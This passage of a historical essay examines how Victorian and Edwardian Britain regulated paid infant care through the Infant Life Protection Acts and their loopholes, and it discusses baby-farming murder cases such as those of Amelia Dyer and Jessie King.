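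Most of the chief constables were untroubled by this. Of the eleven who answered directly about evasion, nine had never come across any. One reported that his men closely watched "places of entertainment" and anywhere else that people might break the Act. He may have been thinking of a different Act, since such places were unlikely to contain a hidden baby. Most of the replies did not mention any system of inspection, and a force that is not looking for evasion will have no cases to report.

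Edinburgh was the exception. Its chief constable, William Henderson, had told the 1890 committee that the Act was a "dead letter". The city's medical officer of health was supposed to keep the register, but nobody carried out routine inspections. In 1896 the Edinburgh police were taking regular steps to detect evasion, though they preferred not to publish what those steps were. They had looked harder than any other force, and theirs was the only reply that criticised the Act.

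*The New Infant Life Protection Act*, published in the journal in 1898, blamed neglect for the old Act having no practical effect outside London. Neglect was certainly part of the cause, but some ways of evading the Act would have worked just as well against a diligent authority.

### Carers who never registered

Bessy Binmore starved an infant to death in her house, and in March 1875 the Exeter Assizes sentenced her to twelve years' penal servitude. Three other infants in her care had died there in the previous eighteen months. Hansard records that her house was unregistered. The judge, Mr Justice Lush, was surprised to learn that the local authorities had done nothing to enforce the Act and had not provided a register, so even a conscientious carer there could not have registered.

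Lyon Playfair had expected a run of deaths in a carer's house to alert the public and lead to the loss of her registration. Binmore's house had such a run of deaths, but she was not registered.

Charley, who had introduced the Act, asked Cross to send a circular telling local authorities to enforce it. Cross hoped the case would prompt them to do their duty. He suggested that Charley first ask for a return of all registered houses in the country, which would at least have shown how few there were.

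Exeter's Poor Law guardians raised the matter again four years later. Worried about rising infant mortality, they asked the government to bring carers with only one infant under the Act and to stop people burying supposedly stillborn children without a medical certificate. Hansard reports that Cross consulted the Local Government Board, the department that supervised local authorities, and it advised him that neither change was practicable. He pointed out that Parliament had already considered and rejected both. By then he had sent a circular asking local authorities and the police to enforce the existing Act. Any effect the circular had was mostly gone by 1896 in the towns that answered the *British Medical Journal*.

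From 1872, a house in Montpelier Row, Brompton, London, operated openly as a nursery for infants without registering. *Infant death, child care and the state* reports that this was discovered only in August 1877, when an infant died suddenly and a coroner held an inquest. Police reports from 1872 and 1875 suggest that officers were unsure who had jurisdiction and what they were meant to do about the Act. Somebody could have discovered the nursery without a right of entry, by checking whether the house was on the nearly empty register.

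### One infant at a time

The Act applied only to carers with two or more infants under a year old, so a woman could keep one baby and any number of older children without registering. Athelstan Braxton Hicks, the coroner for Mid-Surrey, called this "sweating infants", and it became the Act's best-known loophole.

The rule limited how many infants a woman could have at once, but not how many she could have in a year. If she took a new baby every two months for £5, the lowest premium Benjamin Waugh reported in 1890, and each one died or left before the next arrived, she would receive six infants and £30 in a year without breaking the law. Because the Act did not apply to her, the most dangerous kind of carer, she did not have to report deaths to the coroner, and Playfair's warning system never started.

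In 1896 Edinburgh's chief constable knew of many people who had adopted several children, but of none who had taken a child under twelve months until the others had passed that age. One would expect this pattern if people were timing their adoptions to avoid the register, but a woman who wanted a family, or who could manage only one small baby at a time, might have spaced the children the same way. The police had no means of telling these cases apart.

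Smith thought few carers in London could be breaking the law, since the council employed two inspectors. Two people could hardly have watched a whole city, especially when one was also responsible for shops. She may still have been right in a narrow sense, because a woman with only one infant was not breaking the law. The more clearly carers understood this threshold, the fewer offences there would have been for an inspector to find.

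### Moving children, and deaths in registered houses

The register listed carers and their houses, but nobody had to tell the authorities where a particular child had gone. Babey and Smith both complained that they lost track of carers who moved house and of children who passed between houses. Amelia Dyer, the most notorious murderer in the trade, moved from Bristol to Reading after a children's charity became suspicious of her.

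Go-betweens took advantage of this. In autumn 1888 Braxton Hicks held an inquest at Tooting on an infant called Isaac Arnold, also known as John Bailey. Jane Arnold, a procurer, had placed him with Jessie Chapman, a registered carer. She had sent Chapman other children too. Isaac's health soon failed and he died, probably because Chapman had fed him badly.

*The Times* reported that Arnold advertised to adopt children and collected each child from its parents with a premium. She then placed the child with a foster mother, usually promising to pay by the week, and typically disappeared. Some foster mothers kept the children at their own expense, and some of the children died.

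Weekly nursing protected a child mainly by giving the carer an interest in keeping it alive, and the arrangement removed that interest. The parents had paid once and thought the matter settled. The foster mother had agreed to weekly payments that stopped coming, and she often had no parent to ask for more. Chapman was the only person in the chain who had to register, and Arnold, who had taken the parents' money, was not on any list. Braxton Hicks called Arnold the head of a "most pernicious system" and said that the Act was "totally incompetent" to deal with the case.

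Isaac's death also shows how little registration proved about feeding. When a woman applied, the authority could judge whether she and her house seemed suitable. A certificate of good character was some evidence of that, but very little evidence of how she would bottle-feed a baby every few hours afterwards, particularly if she was ignorant rather than cruel.

Another registered carer, a Mrs Nibbs, lost a child in the same way as Chapman. In January 1889 the *Daily News* reported an inquest in Kennington on an eight-month-old girl who had died from neglect in her care. The two deaths are consistent with Babey's impression that children in registered houses were mostly well kept, and we cannot calculate a death rate from them without knowing how many infants passed through those houses. But they show that a mother could not assume her child was safe because the carer was registered.

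### The bill of 1890

The Tooting jury joined Braxton Hicks in asking for a wider Act. Hansard shows that Courtney Kenny, a Liberal MP, raised their recommendation in the Commons in December 1888. He pointed out that the Metropolitan Board of Works had proposed the same thing in 1881 and several other years. This time the government agreed that the law needed changing. It consulted the larger towns and introduced a bill in February 1890.

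The bill would have required anyone who took in even one child under five for more than 24 hours to use a registered house. It would have let officers visit any house where they had reason to believe somebody was keeping such a child for payment. The second reading began late on the evening of 17 March, and one speaker guessed that few of the members present had read any of the bill.

Hansard's *Infant Life Protection Bill (No. 142)* gives the debate in full. Most of the objections were about people who were plainly not baby farmers. John Kelly, a London member, described a working man who needed a neighbour to take his other children because one had a fever. If he paid her anything, she would have to register her home as a baby farm. Other members mentioned parents in India, labourers who left their children with neighbours during the harvest, and city children who stayed in country cottages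 for their health. Gavin Clark, who had been a doctor at Edinburgh's maternity hospital, said that poor people who looked after illegitimate children out of kindness would think registration an indignity, and that the bill would "manufacture criminals".

Kelly also complained that the bill did nothing about lump-sum payments, though these were behind the worst cases. Jacob Bright, who had opposed regulating day nurseries in 1871, said nobody had ever brought the House a more objectionable proposal than the visiting clause.

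The Women's Suffrage Journal attacked the bill that April on grounds close to those of 1871. It argued that the ordinary criminal law should punish actual cruelty, and objected that a woman could go to prison for looking after a child well in an unregistered house. It added that if there had to be inspectors, they should be women.

The 1872 threshold of two infants exempted both the neighbour who helped by taking in one baby and the woman who killed one baby at a time. The two looked alike from outside the house, so Parliament could not bring the killer under the Act without bringing in the neighbour too. Henry Matthews, the Home Secretary, more or less conceded this when he said that it might be impossible to strike at the blots in the law without hitting some innocent people, and that the question was whether the good outweighed the harm.

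An attempt to adjourn the debate failed by 151 votes to 17, and the House sent the bill to a select committee. The committee's members, listed in Hansard's *Infant Life Protection Bill*, included Kelly and Walter M'Laren, who had both attacked the bill in the debate. The committee heard six witnesses over four days. None was a doctor, a carer, or a mother who had used one.

Braxton Hicks wanted every house that took in a child under five for pay to be registered, and carers to tell the council when a child left. Babey agreed, and would also have ended the exemptions for charities and workhouses. George Gregory of the Foundling Hospital and Joanna Hill, who helped to run a scheme that placed pauper children with families, objected to losing their exemptions. They said they already inspected their own nurses, and good women would refuse the work if it meant registering as baby farmers. The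 stigma was probably a real obstacle, but if the exemptions stayed, the authorities would have had to rely on the charities' own account of how good their inspections were.

The Prevention of Cruelty to Children Act of 1889 already provided one legal way into a house. A magistrate could issue a warrant if there was reasonable cause to suspect that somebody was ill-treating or neglecting a child. Henderson said people rarely applied for one. Babey later told the Lords that the cruelty law was no help with neglected infants because it was so hard to prove cruelty rather than ignorance. The Act also required grounds for suspicion before anyone could enter, and with a baby most of the evidence was inside the house.

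The Charity Organisation Society believed in reserving charity for the deserving and making individuals responsible for themselves. Its secretary, Charles Loch, told the committee that the 1872 Act was sufficient as it stood and that better enforcement of the cruelty law would protect the children. He also opposed a ban on lump-sum adoptions, saying they sometimes benefited the child, but he did not explain how and the committee did not ask him to.

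Loch's case was stronger than his isolation on the committee suggests. Exeter had not even provided a register, and nobody had noticed an open nursery in Brompton for five years, so it was reasonable to ask why authorities that had ignored a small duty would carry out a large one. But better enforcement could not have reached a carer who kept one infant at a time, because she was obeying the Act. Loch also told the committee that he wanted inspectors, preferably women, to visit the homes where children were kept, but the 1872 Act gave inspectors no power to insist on entry.

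The committee's amended bill kept the age limit of five. It would have given officers the power to inspect, with a warrant if the occupier refused them. The register would have recorded where each child had spent the previous three months, which might have exposed procurers like Jane Arnold. The bill exempted relatives, chartered charities, boarded-out pauper children, guardians of children with parents in India, and children sent to the seaside for their health. Then the session ran out of time, and the government withdrew the bill on 6 August 1890. The withdrawal attracted so little notice that Joanna Hill, who had given evidence on the bill, wrote to the *Englishwoman's Review* the following January as if the bill were still before the Commons.

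In March 1891, after several convictions for manslaughter, an MP asked Matthews to control the newspaper advertisements through which carers obtained children. According to Hansard, Matthews declined because the advertisements did not invite anybody to do anything necessarily illegal. He added that the police found them useful for locating baby farms.

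## How hidden deaths came to light, 1888–1896

Campaigners had been following up such advertisements since 1868, when Ernest Hart, the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, investigated the trade in London. Evans (1959) describes his method in *Baby Farming in England*. Hart answered notices for private homes where ladies "temporarily indisposed" could stay and leave a baby behind. He or his colleague Alfred Wiltshire then called on the proprietors, pretending to act for a client. Hart also placed an advertisement offering to pay someone to adopt a child. He received 333 replies and visited some of the senders.

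The visits uncovered thriving small businesses. Some owners sold abortions. Others thought abortion too risky and let the pregnancy run to at least seven months, so that they could neglect the baby and pass it off as stillborn. Hart concluded that anyone could get rid of any number of children for £10 each.

The 333 replies show how easily a parent with money could find someone to take a child, but not how many of those people were dangerous. Hart's own reports said that many respectable people made a poor living by nursing infants and were fond of them. The replies may also have come from fewer than 333 people, since traders often used several names. A *Pall Mall Gazette* article of the same year, which a New Zealand newspaper reprinted as *An Abomination*, traced several advertisements to one house in Camberwell, where one woman offered rooms for a secret confinement and another offered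 to adopt. The writer was sure that four-fifths of the children went to "steady neglect and organised starvation". But the evidence was mostly letters about handing children over, which could not show what happened to them afterwards.

The government did not act on Hart's findings. According to Evans, the Home Secretary said in March 1868 that the practices described were already crimes and that it was not his duty to act as public prosecutor. That summer the Duke of Marlborough told the Lords that the system was too well known to need an inquiry and was a matter for the police. Hansard shows that he also suggested registering the houses, or licensing them and having qualified officers inspect them periodically. Charles Cameron's agents later used decoys in Scotland too.

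### The NSPCC's inquiry

The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC) began in London in 1884. Its founder, Benjamin Waugh, described the society's own decoy inquiry in *Baby Farming*. The society picked adoption advertisements haphazardly from newspapers around the country, wrote to the advertisers under cover and met some of them. It could not always see the advertiser's home and never saw the place where it believed the child would end up.

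The inquiry was good at exposing lies. One woman wrote on mourning paper that she had one surviving daughter, when she had ten living children. Another carried a vicar's testimonial, though her own clergyman did not know what she did for a living. In one year she had received at least 24 babies under the pretence of adopting them, and none was still with her.

Some advertisers went much further in conversation. One turned down £25 with a child and £25 at its death because she had better offers, and asked for £60. Another agreed to take £100 for a child who would be dead within three months. Her agreement is alarming evidence, though a swindler who only wanted the money might have agreed too. The inquiry left these women free to carry on, because the society had neither the documents nor the witnesses to take such conversations to court, and Waugh promised not to inform on anyone who recognised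 herself in his account.

Waugh sorted the advertisers into good, doubtful and criminal, but did not say how many were in each group, how many advertisements the society answered or how many replies it received. The society found one of the worst houses he described, where five starving children lay in a labourer's back room, during its ordinary work against cruelty, and only afterwards connected it to an advertiser.

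In April 1891 an MP told the Commons that the society had a practically complete list of the newspapers that printed these advertisements, and asked the Home Secretary, Henry Matthews, to urge their editors to stop. Hansard records that Matthews had not received the list and doubted that a circular would have any influence.

### Inquests and death certificates

One network that the NSPCC approached grew suspicious, and three of its correspondents in Manchester stopped writing at the same time. An infant's death later exposed a woman in the same network, whom Waugh called Mrs S. In March 1890 she had written to an expectant mother that she lived with her husband and a servant girl, and was grieving for a daughter who had died of diphtheria. She asked for £15 and settled for £10.

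The baby died within a week of the handover. It was six weeks old and very emaciated, and weighed little more than four pounds. At the inquest Mrs S. said she had gone into the business because she was in debt. She had four other children in a two-roomed cottage, most of them "adopted" for lump sums. Another child had died there earlier, and somebody had insured its life without its mother's knowledge. The jury found that the baby had died of "natural causes", because the immediate cause was inflammation of the lungs. Mrs S. burned her letters and prepared to move.

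The finding about the lungs may well have been correct. A starved baby often died of an infection that a stronger one would have survived, and a doctor could truthfully certify the infection without knowing why the baby was so weak. Waugh said that doctors often took the history from the carer and only glanced at the child. One dying child had almost always been naked until the woman looking after it paid twopence at a pawnshop for a clean nightgown in which to take it to a dispensary.

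Athelstan Braxton Hicks, the coroner who had pressed for a wider Act after the Tooting inquest in 1888, was unusually well qualified to question such certificates because he was a barrister who had also studied at Guy's Hospital. He insisted on full post-mortems. In a letter to *The Times* in 1889, he complained that doctors certified deaths from "marasmus" (wasting) or "want of vitality" after seeing a child once, when it was nearly dead. These terms described the child's condition but not what had caused it.

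Even a careful post-mortem could not show whether a carer had meant to kill. Braxton Hicks said that a carer could kill a baby by stuffing it with food it could not digest, so that the more it ate, the weaker it became, and then say she had given it what the family ate. He suspected that this was usually deliberate, and had known people to continue after a doctor warned them, but he admitted that nobody could be certain in any one case. Evidence of a warning removed the excuse of ignorance, but somebody had to have seen the child in time to give one.

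In 1890 an infant in the care of Matilda Muncey, a registered carer in London, died of malnutrition. Pearman reports that five or six children had died in her house, while other accounts give 12 deaths among 36 children. Samuel Babey, London's inspector, told the inquest that she had broken the registration rules several times. The jury returned a verdict of manslaughter, but the magistrates' court cleared her. The London County Council then prosecuted her for leaving the child off her register, and she received a month's hard labour. Alfred Spencer was therefore wrong when he told the Lords in 1896 that there had been no prosecutions under the Act.

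Muncey's record of 12 deaths among 36 children was close to the 30 per cent death rate that The Spectator had given for hand-fed babies in 1870, but more than three times the 10 per cent that Evans gives for infants in London's registered houses in 1894–95. To use a run of deaths as evidence, a coroner needed to know how many healthy children of the same age would have died in decent care, and nobody had a reliable figure.

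Evans also gives a death rate of 20 per cent for the unregistered houses the council knew about, which held 510 children. The difference may show that registration helped, but it may also reflect which houses the council found. If the council learned of unregistered houses through deaths, the houses it knew about would have had a higher death rate than the ones it never found.

### Jessie King, 1889

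Jessie King was a laundry worker in Edinburgh who lived with an older man, Thomas Pearson. In 1887 she took a three-month-old boy, Walter Campbell, whose mother had died. His father, David Findlay, paid her £5. According to Pearman, the boy's aunt had offered to bring him up if Findlay paid for his keep, but Findlay preferred to make a single payment. Walter soon disappeared. King later took in Alexander Gunn and Violet Tomlinson and strangled them both.

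Boys playing football in the street found a child's body wrapped in a waterproof coat. The police searched King's home and found a second body in a closet. She confessed, and her trial opened in February 1889. Medical evidence showed that the children had been strangled, so the jury did not have to distinguish starvation from illness. It convicted her in three minutes, and she was hanged in March.

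Several people had known part of the story:

- Findlay knew that he had given up Walter for £5, but had no reason to expect to see him again.
- Catherine Whyte, a servant, knew that she had sent King her child with £3. Her work made it impossible to look after the child herself.
- Violet's grandmother knew only that she had handed over Violet.
- Witnesses at the trial had noticed the comings and goings at King's home, but an arrangement to nurse a child could end for innocent reasons.
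- Pearson lived with the children and shared the money. He swore that he had not known that any of them had died.

Pearson was the only one of them well placed to notice that one child after another had vanished, and he had the least to gain from asking. King may not have had to register either, if she kept to one infant at a time. The police had found two bodies. Walter was probably a third victim, and Pearman estimates about five, including a child of King's own. There was not enough evidence to try her for the others.

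### Amelia Dyer, 1879–1896

Amelia Dyer had trained as a nurse and ran a lying-in house and baby farm in Bristol. In 1879 a doctor became suspicious because she had asked him to certify so many deaths. A newspaper reported that seven children in her care had died in about two years, along with two of her own. The inquest jury censured her, but the authorities could not prove she had caused the deaths. They prosecuted her under the 1872 Act for receiving children in an unregistered house, and she was given the maximum sentence of six months, with hard labour.

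The Act punished Dyer, though only for failing to register. Bourke (2021), in *Amelia Dyer and Baby Killing*, mentions speculation that prison persuaded her to switch from weekly payments to lump sums. She also stopped asking doctors for death certificates and disposed of the bodies herself. If her conviction was the reason for these changes, she had learned from it to avoid the kind of evidence that had exposed her.

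By the spring of 1896 many people had reason to suspect her:

- **A governess** had left a child with Dyer in 1890, later married the father and tried to get the child back. When Dyer showed her a baby, she undressed it and found that it lacked her child's birthmark.
- **The police** called on Dyer in October 1891 and came back with the governess in April 1894. On the first visit Dyer said that she had passed the child to somebody else and did not know where it was. They did not arrest her either time.
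- **Asylum and hospital doctors** treated her after breakdowns and overdoses, several of which followed visits from the governess or the police. The prosecution later said she had faked her madness to escape inquiries. Pearman thinks she may really have been ill.
- **The NSPCC** suspected her in Bristol in 1895. That August she moved to Caversham, near Reading.
- **Jane Smith**, an elderly woman whom Dyer had met in a workhouse infirmary, lived with her and saw the children arrive.
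- **The mothers** wrote to ask how their children were. Each knew about one child and had usually met Dyer under a false name.

Nobody had the job of collecting these reports under one carer's name. Dyer changed her name often and moved between towns whose police did not routinely share information. Waugh had complained in 1890 that a conviction for neglect in one place did not count in the next because nobody there had heard of it. The NSPCC came closest to connecting the evidence, since it had suspected Dyer in Bristol and Smith eventually spoke to one of its officers.

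On 30 March 1896 a bargeman pulled a parcel from the Thames at Reading containing the body of Helena Fry, a baby girl with tape tied round her neck. A detective made out the name "Mrs Thomas" and an address on the wrapping paper. Bourke credits this clue with leading the police to Dyer, while Pearman credits Smith's tip. Both may have helped. The police watched the house, used a young woman as a decoy client, and arrested Dyer on 4 April.

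Dyer killed two more children after the bargeman found the parcel, while the police were still working out who she was. On 31 March she took Doris Marmon from her mother Evelina, a barmaid in Cheltenham, who had wanted to pay weekly but gave in and paid £10. The next day Dyer received a boy called Harry Simmons. She strangled both children and on 2 April put their bodies in the river in a carpet bag.

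In May, an Old Bailey jury rejected Dyer's insanity defence and took about five minutes to convict her of murdering Doris. Dyer was hanged on 10 June. Counts of the bodies police recovered range from five to seven.

The much larger totals are estimates. Bourke says that Dyer murdered around 300 infants, assuming ten a year for thirty years. She calls this an obvious underestimate because Dyer received twenty children in her last two months of business. But those months are a poor guide to a career that included prison, asylums and work in a corset factory, and Dyer did not necessarily kill every child she received. According to a cable in the Thames Star's *The Baby Farming Horror* (1896), she had taken in twenty infants since Christmas and investigators had traced only eight. Some of the other twelve may have gone to other carers. Dyer very probably killed many more children than the police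 found, but the total is unknown.

Bourke also reports that the Metropolitan Police found the bodies of 225 infants in the year to April 1896. They can't all have been victims of baby farmers, because some mothers killed their newborns themselves, and others may have abandoned stillborn babies to avoid paying for a funeral.

### The warrant power of 1889

After August 1889, under section 6 of the *Prevention of Cruelty to, and Protection of, Children Act 1889*, a magistrate could issue a warrant for the police to enter a house like Dyer's, but only after someone acting in good faith for a child had given information on oath. If the information satisfied the magistrate, a senior police officer could enter the house, by force if necessary, and take the child to a place of safety.

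This was a strong power once the police had a warrant, and Waugh welcomed it. Edinburgh's chief constable had said that people rarely applied for one, and the wording helps to explain why. The informant needed to know about a particular child and where it was. The governess had grounds for suspicion, but Dyer said that the child had gone elsewhere, so the governess had no house to name.

Neighbours often knew which house was a baby farm but kept quiet. Waugh quotes one who said, "You gets no thanks for interfering for them sort of children." Mothers had reason to avoid the magistrates because court proceedings could put the story of a child's birth into the newspapers. Waugh knew of five cases in which this had happened, and used them to argue for regular supervision, which might protect a child without exposing its mother.

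The Act still helped bring cruelty to light. *Modern Sociology*, an 1898 article in *The Hospital* by an unnamed official, said that the number of cruelty and neglect cases reaching the courts had risen enormously, and partly credited the NSPCC with uncovering them. The increase may therefore reflect better detection as well as more cruelty.

### How early each source could act

| Source | Earliest point at which it could help | What it could miss |
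|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Before a carer received the child | What she did with real children; carers who did not advertise or who grew suspicious |
| Neighbours and people in the household | While the child was alive | Quiet starvation indoors; children who stayed only a few days |
| Inquests | After a death, but perhaps in time for other children in the house | Deaths that a doctor certified as natural; bodies that nobody reported |
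| Found bodies | After a death and often after several | Children who died slowly and had an ordinary funeral; the killer's name, unless something on the body or its wrapping gave it away |

The sources that could give the earliest warning gave the weakest proof. A decoy might identify a dangerous woman before she had harmed anyone, but could show only what she was willing to say. A strangled baby in the river was proof of murder, but by then other children might be dead. The police did best when they combined sources, as in the Margaret Waters and Reading cases, although bodies had already turned up in both. Sergeant Relf had found Waters with a decoy reply and a grandfather's identification. The Reading police had a name on a parcel, a decoy and probably Smith's tip.

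The women hanged as a result of these methods were therefore not a fair sample of those who killed. King and Dyer strangled children and hid the bodies, which made murder easy to prove once somebody found the bodies. A carer who starved a child over several weeks could call a doctor, obtain a death certificate and hold a funeral. Waugh believed that the law was leading carers to choose the slower method. He could not show how many had done so, because the more successful they were, the more their victims looked like babies who had died of illness.

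## Compulsory visits and the one-child exemption, 1897–1908

The best practical argument for a right to inspect was that a visitor might still save a baby whose carer was slowly starving it. A House of Lords committee considering the question heard its first witness on 24 April 1896, while Amelia Dyer was awaiting trial. The bill before the committee, sponsored by the London County Council, would have extended registration to anyone who took in even one child under five for pay. According to Hansard, the NSPCC sent the committee its own bill so that members would have its proposals before they questioned Benjamin Waugh.

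The Earl of Denbigh chaired the seven-member committee. Pearman points out that it heard from far more women than the committees of 1871 and 1890 had. The women included charity workers, an inspector and two health visitors from Manchester, but no mother who had paid for care and no woman who provided it.

### Who should visit

Almost every witness wanted somebody to visit the children, but they disagreed about who. Athelstan Braxton Hicks preferred the police, because investigating crime was their job. Isabel Smith, one of London's two inspectors, and Marian Mason, who inspected boarded-out pauper children for the government, thought carers would object to policemen. Other witnesses suggested the NSPCC, Poor Law officers or volunteers. Lord Thring, a member of the committee, asked Samuel Babey whether a council officer should be able to enter Thring's own house if the officer suspected him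 of keeping a child for pay. Babey said yes, though only in a very serious case.

Manchester already had a working alternative in the Ladies' Health Society's team of health visitors, whose salaries the city council paid. The visitors had few official powers and called on poor families as friends. If a child seemed to be in danger, they told the NSPCC but tried to keep this secret, because families who found out might not let them in again. One visitor, Mrs Bostock, thought ignorance killed more infants than malice did.

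A friendly visitor could teach a willing carer how to feed a baby, and might see more of the household than a policeman would. But she could enter only if the carer let her, and each time she reported someone she risked becoming unwelcome in the whole street. The committee wanted the law to provide friendly visitors and give them compulsory powers. It concluded that the inspectors should be women and that men would probably do more harm than good.

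Mrs Crowder of the Charity Organisation Society opposed the bill altogether. She said it would discourage neighbours from taking in each other's children during an illness, and that the evil was "somewhat exaggerated". She also thought more inspection was unnecessary because district nurses and other visitors already called on the poor. But those visitors came by invitation, so a woman who was starving a baby could refuse to let them in.

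Mrs Crowder had better evidence for her claim that the poorest families did not mind being inspected but slightly better-off ones resented it. Her own servants had told her that their parents often took in nurse-children and would stop if inspectors came. If these families were typical, inspection would drive away some of the most comfortable homes and leave the poorest. The charities repeated their 1890 warning that good foster parents would refuse to register as baby farmers.

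### What the committee decided

The committee replaced registration with a duty to notify. A carer would have to tell the local authority that she had taken in children, and the authority would send someone to see them. Denbigh told the Lords in July 1896 that the important thing was to know where the children were and who was keeping them for profit. The Home Office's spokesman agreed, saying that respectable carers did not want their names on a register alongside professional baby farmers. Notification would still put a carer's name in an official file, but she would no longer have to apply for approval.

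The committee also decided to leave out carers with only one child. Hansard gives several reasons for this:

- Most of the worst professionals took in more than one child at a time, so raising the age limit from one year to five would catch them.
- Mothers boarded out very large numbers of single children privately, and a local authority could hardly hope to find them.
- These children were generally no worse off than others of their class in the same neighbourhood.
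- Charities usually placed children singly, so the exemption would keep the law away from their foster homes.
- Inspecting every such home might drive the practice underground and encourage the crimes the bill was meant to prevent.

The higher age limit closed part of the old loophole, because toddlers as well as babies would now count. But a carer could still take infants one at a time and remain exempt. The committee relied on a belief about how the worst carers behaved, but exempting single children gave those carers a reason to change their behaviour.

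Denbigh regretted that this decision meant the law would still not cover go-betweens. The original bill would have made it an offence to pass on a child without notifying the authority or getting its permission. After exempting single children, the committee thought this clause unworkable, though not all its members agreed.

Several peers expected authorities to ignore the new law as they had the old one. One of them, apparently Lord Salisbury, the Prime Minister, objected to putting the cost on the local rates and wanted the Treasury to pay. He said that London sent its illegitimate children to the country to be hidden, and that the bill would make the country districts pay for watching them. Relying on the rates was a serious flaw, because the more carefully a rural authority looked for London's children, the more it would have to spend on them. A member of the committee told the House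 that no Act could make local authorities do their duty, and that he did not expect any great good from the bill but knew it "could do no harm".

The bill ran out of time that session and returned in 1897. According to Hansard, one of its supporters admitted that it would have little effect on deliberate murderers. A law strict enough to stop them, he said, would hurt a hundred innocent people for every criminal it caught. He hoped instead to reduce the slow suffering that foster parents caused through ignorance or indifference. In Manchester between 1891 and 1894, he said, 392 of every 1,000 illegitimate infants died before their first birthday, compared with 174 of every 1,000 legitimate ones. John Tatham, formerly the city's medical officer, had tabulated the deaths himself, so these numbers were far better than the ones Parliament had heard in 1872. But they still did not separate infants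 with paid carers from infants with their mothers.

### What the 1897 Act required

The *Infant Life Protection Act, 1897* became law on 6 August and replaced the Act of 1872 when it took effect on 1 January 1898. It applied to anyone who was paid to keep more than one child under five, away from their parents, for longer than 48 hours. Within those 48 hours, the carer had to give the local authority written notice of each child's name, age and sex, her own name and address, and the name and address of the person who had brought the child. When a child left, she had to report at once who had taken it and where that person lived. Knowingly making a false statement was an offence.

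If every carer had given the required notice, an authority could have followed a child from house to house. Had the rules applied in 1888, Jessie Chapman would have had to name Jane Arnold as the source of the children Arnold sent her. An official who compared Chapman's notices with those from Arnold's other carers could have seen how many children Arnold was placing. But a carer could give only the name she had been told, and go-betweens often used false names. A go-between who kept each child for less than 48 hours did not have to give notice herself.

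The local authority was the London County Council in most of the capital and the Poor Law guardians in the rest of England and Wales. It had to advertise the Act and inquire "from time to time" whether any such carers lived in its district. If it found any, it had to appoint inspectors or authorise women to visit. These duties partly answered peers who had complained that the bill permitted authorities to act but did not require them to, though an authority that found no carers did not have to appoint anyone.

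Inspectors had to see the children and the house, and could give advice. The Act did not specify how often they should visit. A carer who refused to let an inspector in committed an offence, and the inspector could then apply to a magistrate, or to two justices of the peace, for a warrant to enter. She could also apply if she had reason to believe that someone was keeping children under five in breach of the Act. She had to show reasonable grounds on oath, as under the cruelty law of 1889, but she needed no suspicion to visit a carer who had given notice.

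The authority had to limit the number of children under five in the home of each carer who gave notice. Denbigh had told the Lords that crowding small children together was enough to cause many deaths. If the home was so unfit or overcrowded that it endangered a child's health, or the carer was dangerously unfit through "negligence, ignorance, or other cause", the inspector could ask the authority for an order to move the child to a workhouse or another safe place. Babey had found the cruelty law useless against carers who might not know how to feed a baby. Because the new Act covered ignorance, he could have a starving child removed without proving that anybody meant to starve it.

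As before, a carer had to report a child's death to the coroner, who held an inquest unless a doctor's certificate satisfied him. The doctor had to have personally attended or examined the child, but a single visit when the baby was nearly dead met this requirement. The maximum penalty for an offence was still £5 or six months in prison.

The Act exempted relatives, guardians, people nursing pauper children under the Poor Law, hospitals, and institutions run in good faith for religious or charitable purposes. An orphanage like the one in Carlisle Place, Westminster, would therefore have remained outside the Act if it was honestly run.

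Pearman calls the Act "quite revolutionary" because it moved official attention from the fitness of the carer to the welfare of the child. The change was real, but a woman who had lost a child under a removal order, or had a conviction for cruelty, still could not take in even one infant for pay without the authority's written permission. The authority now judged all other carers after the children had arrived, when there was care to inspect. It could no longer refuse them beforehand, so a child might spend its first days with a dangerous carer before any official knew it was there.

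### The two gaps

The first gap was the exemption for a single child. *The New Infant Life Protection Act*, a January 1898 article in the *British Medical Journal*, welcomed the law as an immense improvement but criticised it for repeating the old law's central mistake.

The second gap was in the rule about lump sums, which did apply to a single child. Anyone who took in a child under two for a payment of £20 or less, with no agreement for further payment, had to give notice within 48 hours. A carer could avoid giving notice by asking for £21 or waiting until the child was two. The Act's wording might also have let her avoid it by agreeing to a small further payment later.

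Pearman suggests that Parliament chose £20 because a smaller sum could not support a child for long. A refuge manager had called 5s a week the least a decent nurse should receive, and at that rate £20 would last 80 weeks. A woman who promised to bring up a newborn for £20 was therefore either very generous or not planning to keep her promise. The threshold covered carers who charged suspiciously little, but it did not cover those who took larger sums and had more to gain from a child's early death. If a baby died after four weeks at 5s a week, a carer who had taken £5 would have £4 left, while one who had taken £60 would have £59.

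The rule was also weakly enforced. A carer who failed to give this notice risked losing the payment, which a court could use for the child's benefit, but the Act did not describe her failure as an offence. The duty to report a child's next address appeared in the section on carers with more than one child but not in the lump-sum section.

The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Stoke Newington* criticised both gaps. The medical officer saw no reason to think that a single child was safer than one of several, or that a child taken for more than £20 needed less protection. He added that the police found about 100 dead children in London every year, though many had probably never been in paid care.

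### Ada Chard Williams, 1900

In August 1899 Florence Jones handed over her 21-month-old daughter, Selina, to a woman who called herself Mrs Hewetson and had advertised that she could find homes for children. The woman's real name was Ada Chard Williams. Unknown Misandry (2011) says that the police soon learned who she was but could not prove a murder without a body. Selina had been stunned and strangled, and her body washed up on the bank of the Thames at Battersea on 27 September.

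Executed Today reprints the index entries from *The Times* on the case. The prosecution said that the bodies of two other children, tied up in the same way, had been found in the river that July. The jury convicted Chard Williams of murdering Selina and acquitted her husband. She was hanged at Newgate on 6 March 1900.

Notice was probably due, because Selina was three months short of her second birthday and the fee was far below £20. *Chard-Williams, Ada (c. 1876–1900)* gives the fee as £5, while Unknown Misandry gives £3. If Jones had paid £3 and promised the other £2 later, there was an agreement for further payment, and a lawyer could have argued that the lump-sum rule did not apply. Chard Williams is very unlikely to have given notice in any case, since she had hidden her name even from the mother.

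Selina was alive when she arrived at the house and may have lived for days or weeks, so a visit might have helped, but the authority would have had to find the house through its own inquiries. Chard Williams told the police court that she had passed Selina, alive and well, to another woman. The Act would have required her to report that woman's name and address as soon as Selina left, but only if she had been keeping another infant as well.

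### Amelia Sach and Annie Walters, 1903

Amelia Sach, 29, ran a lying-in house in Finchley, north London, and offered to have the babies adopted. Annie Walters, 54, collected them. History Room's *Sach and Walters* records that their trial opened at the Central Criminal Court on 15 January 1903, before Mr Justice Darling. They were charged with murdering the baby son of a woman named Galley. Walters had taken him to her lodgings, and he died within about three days.

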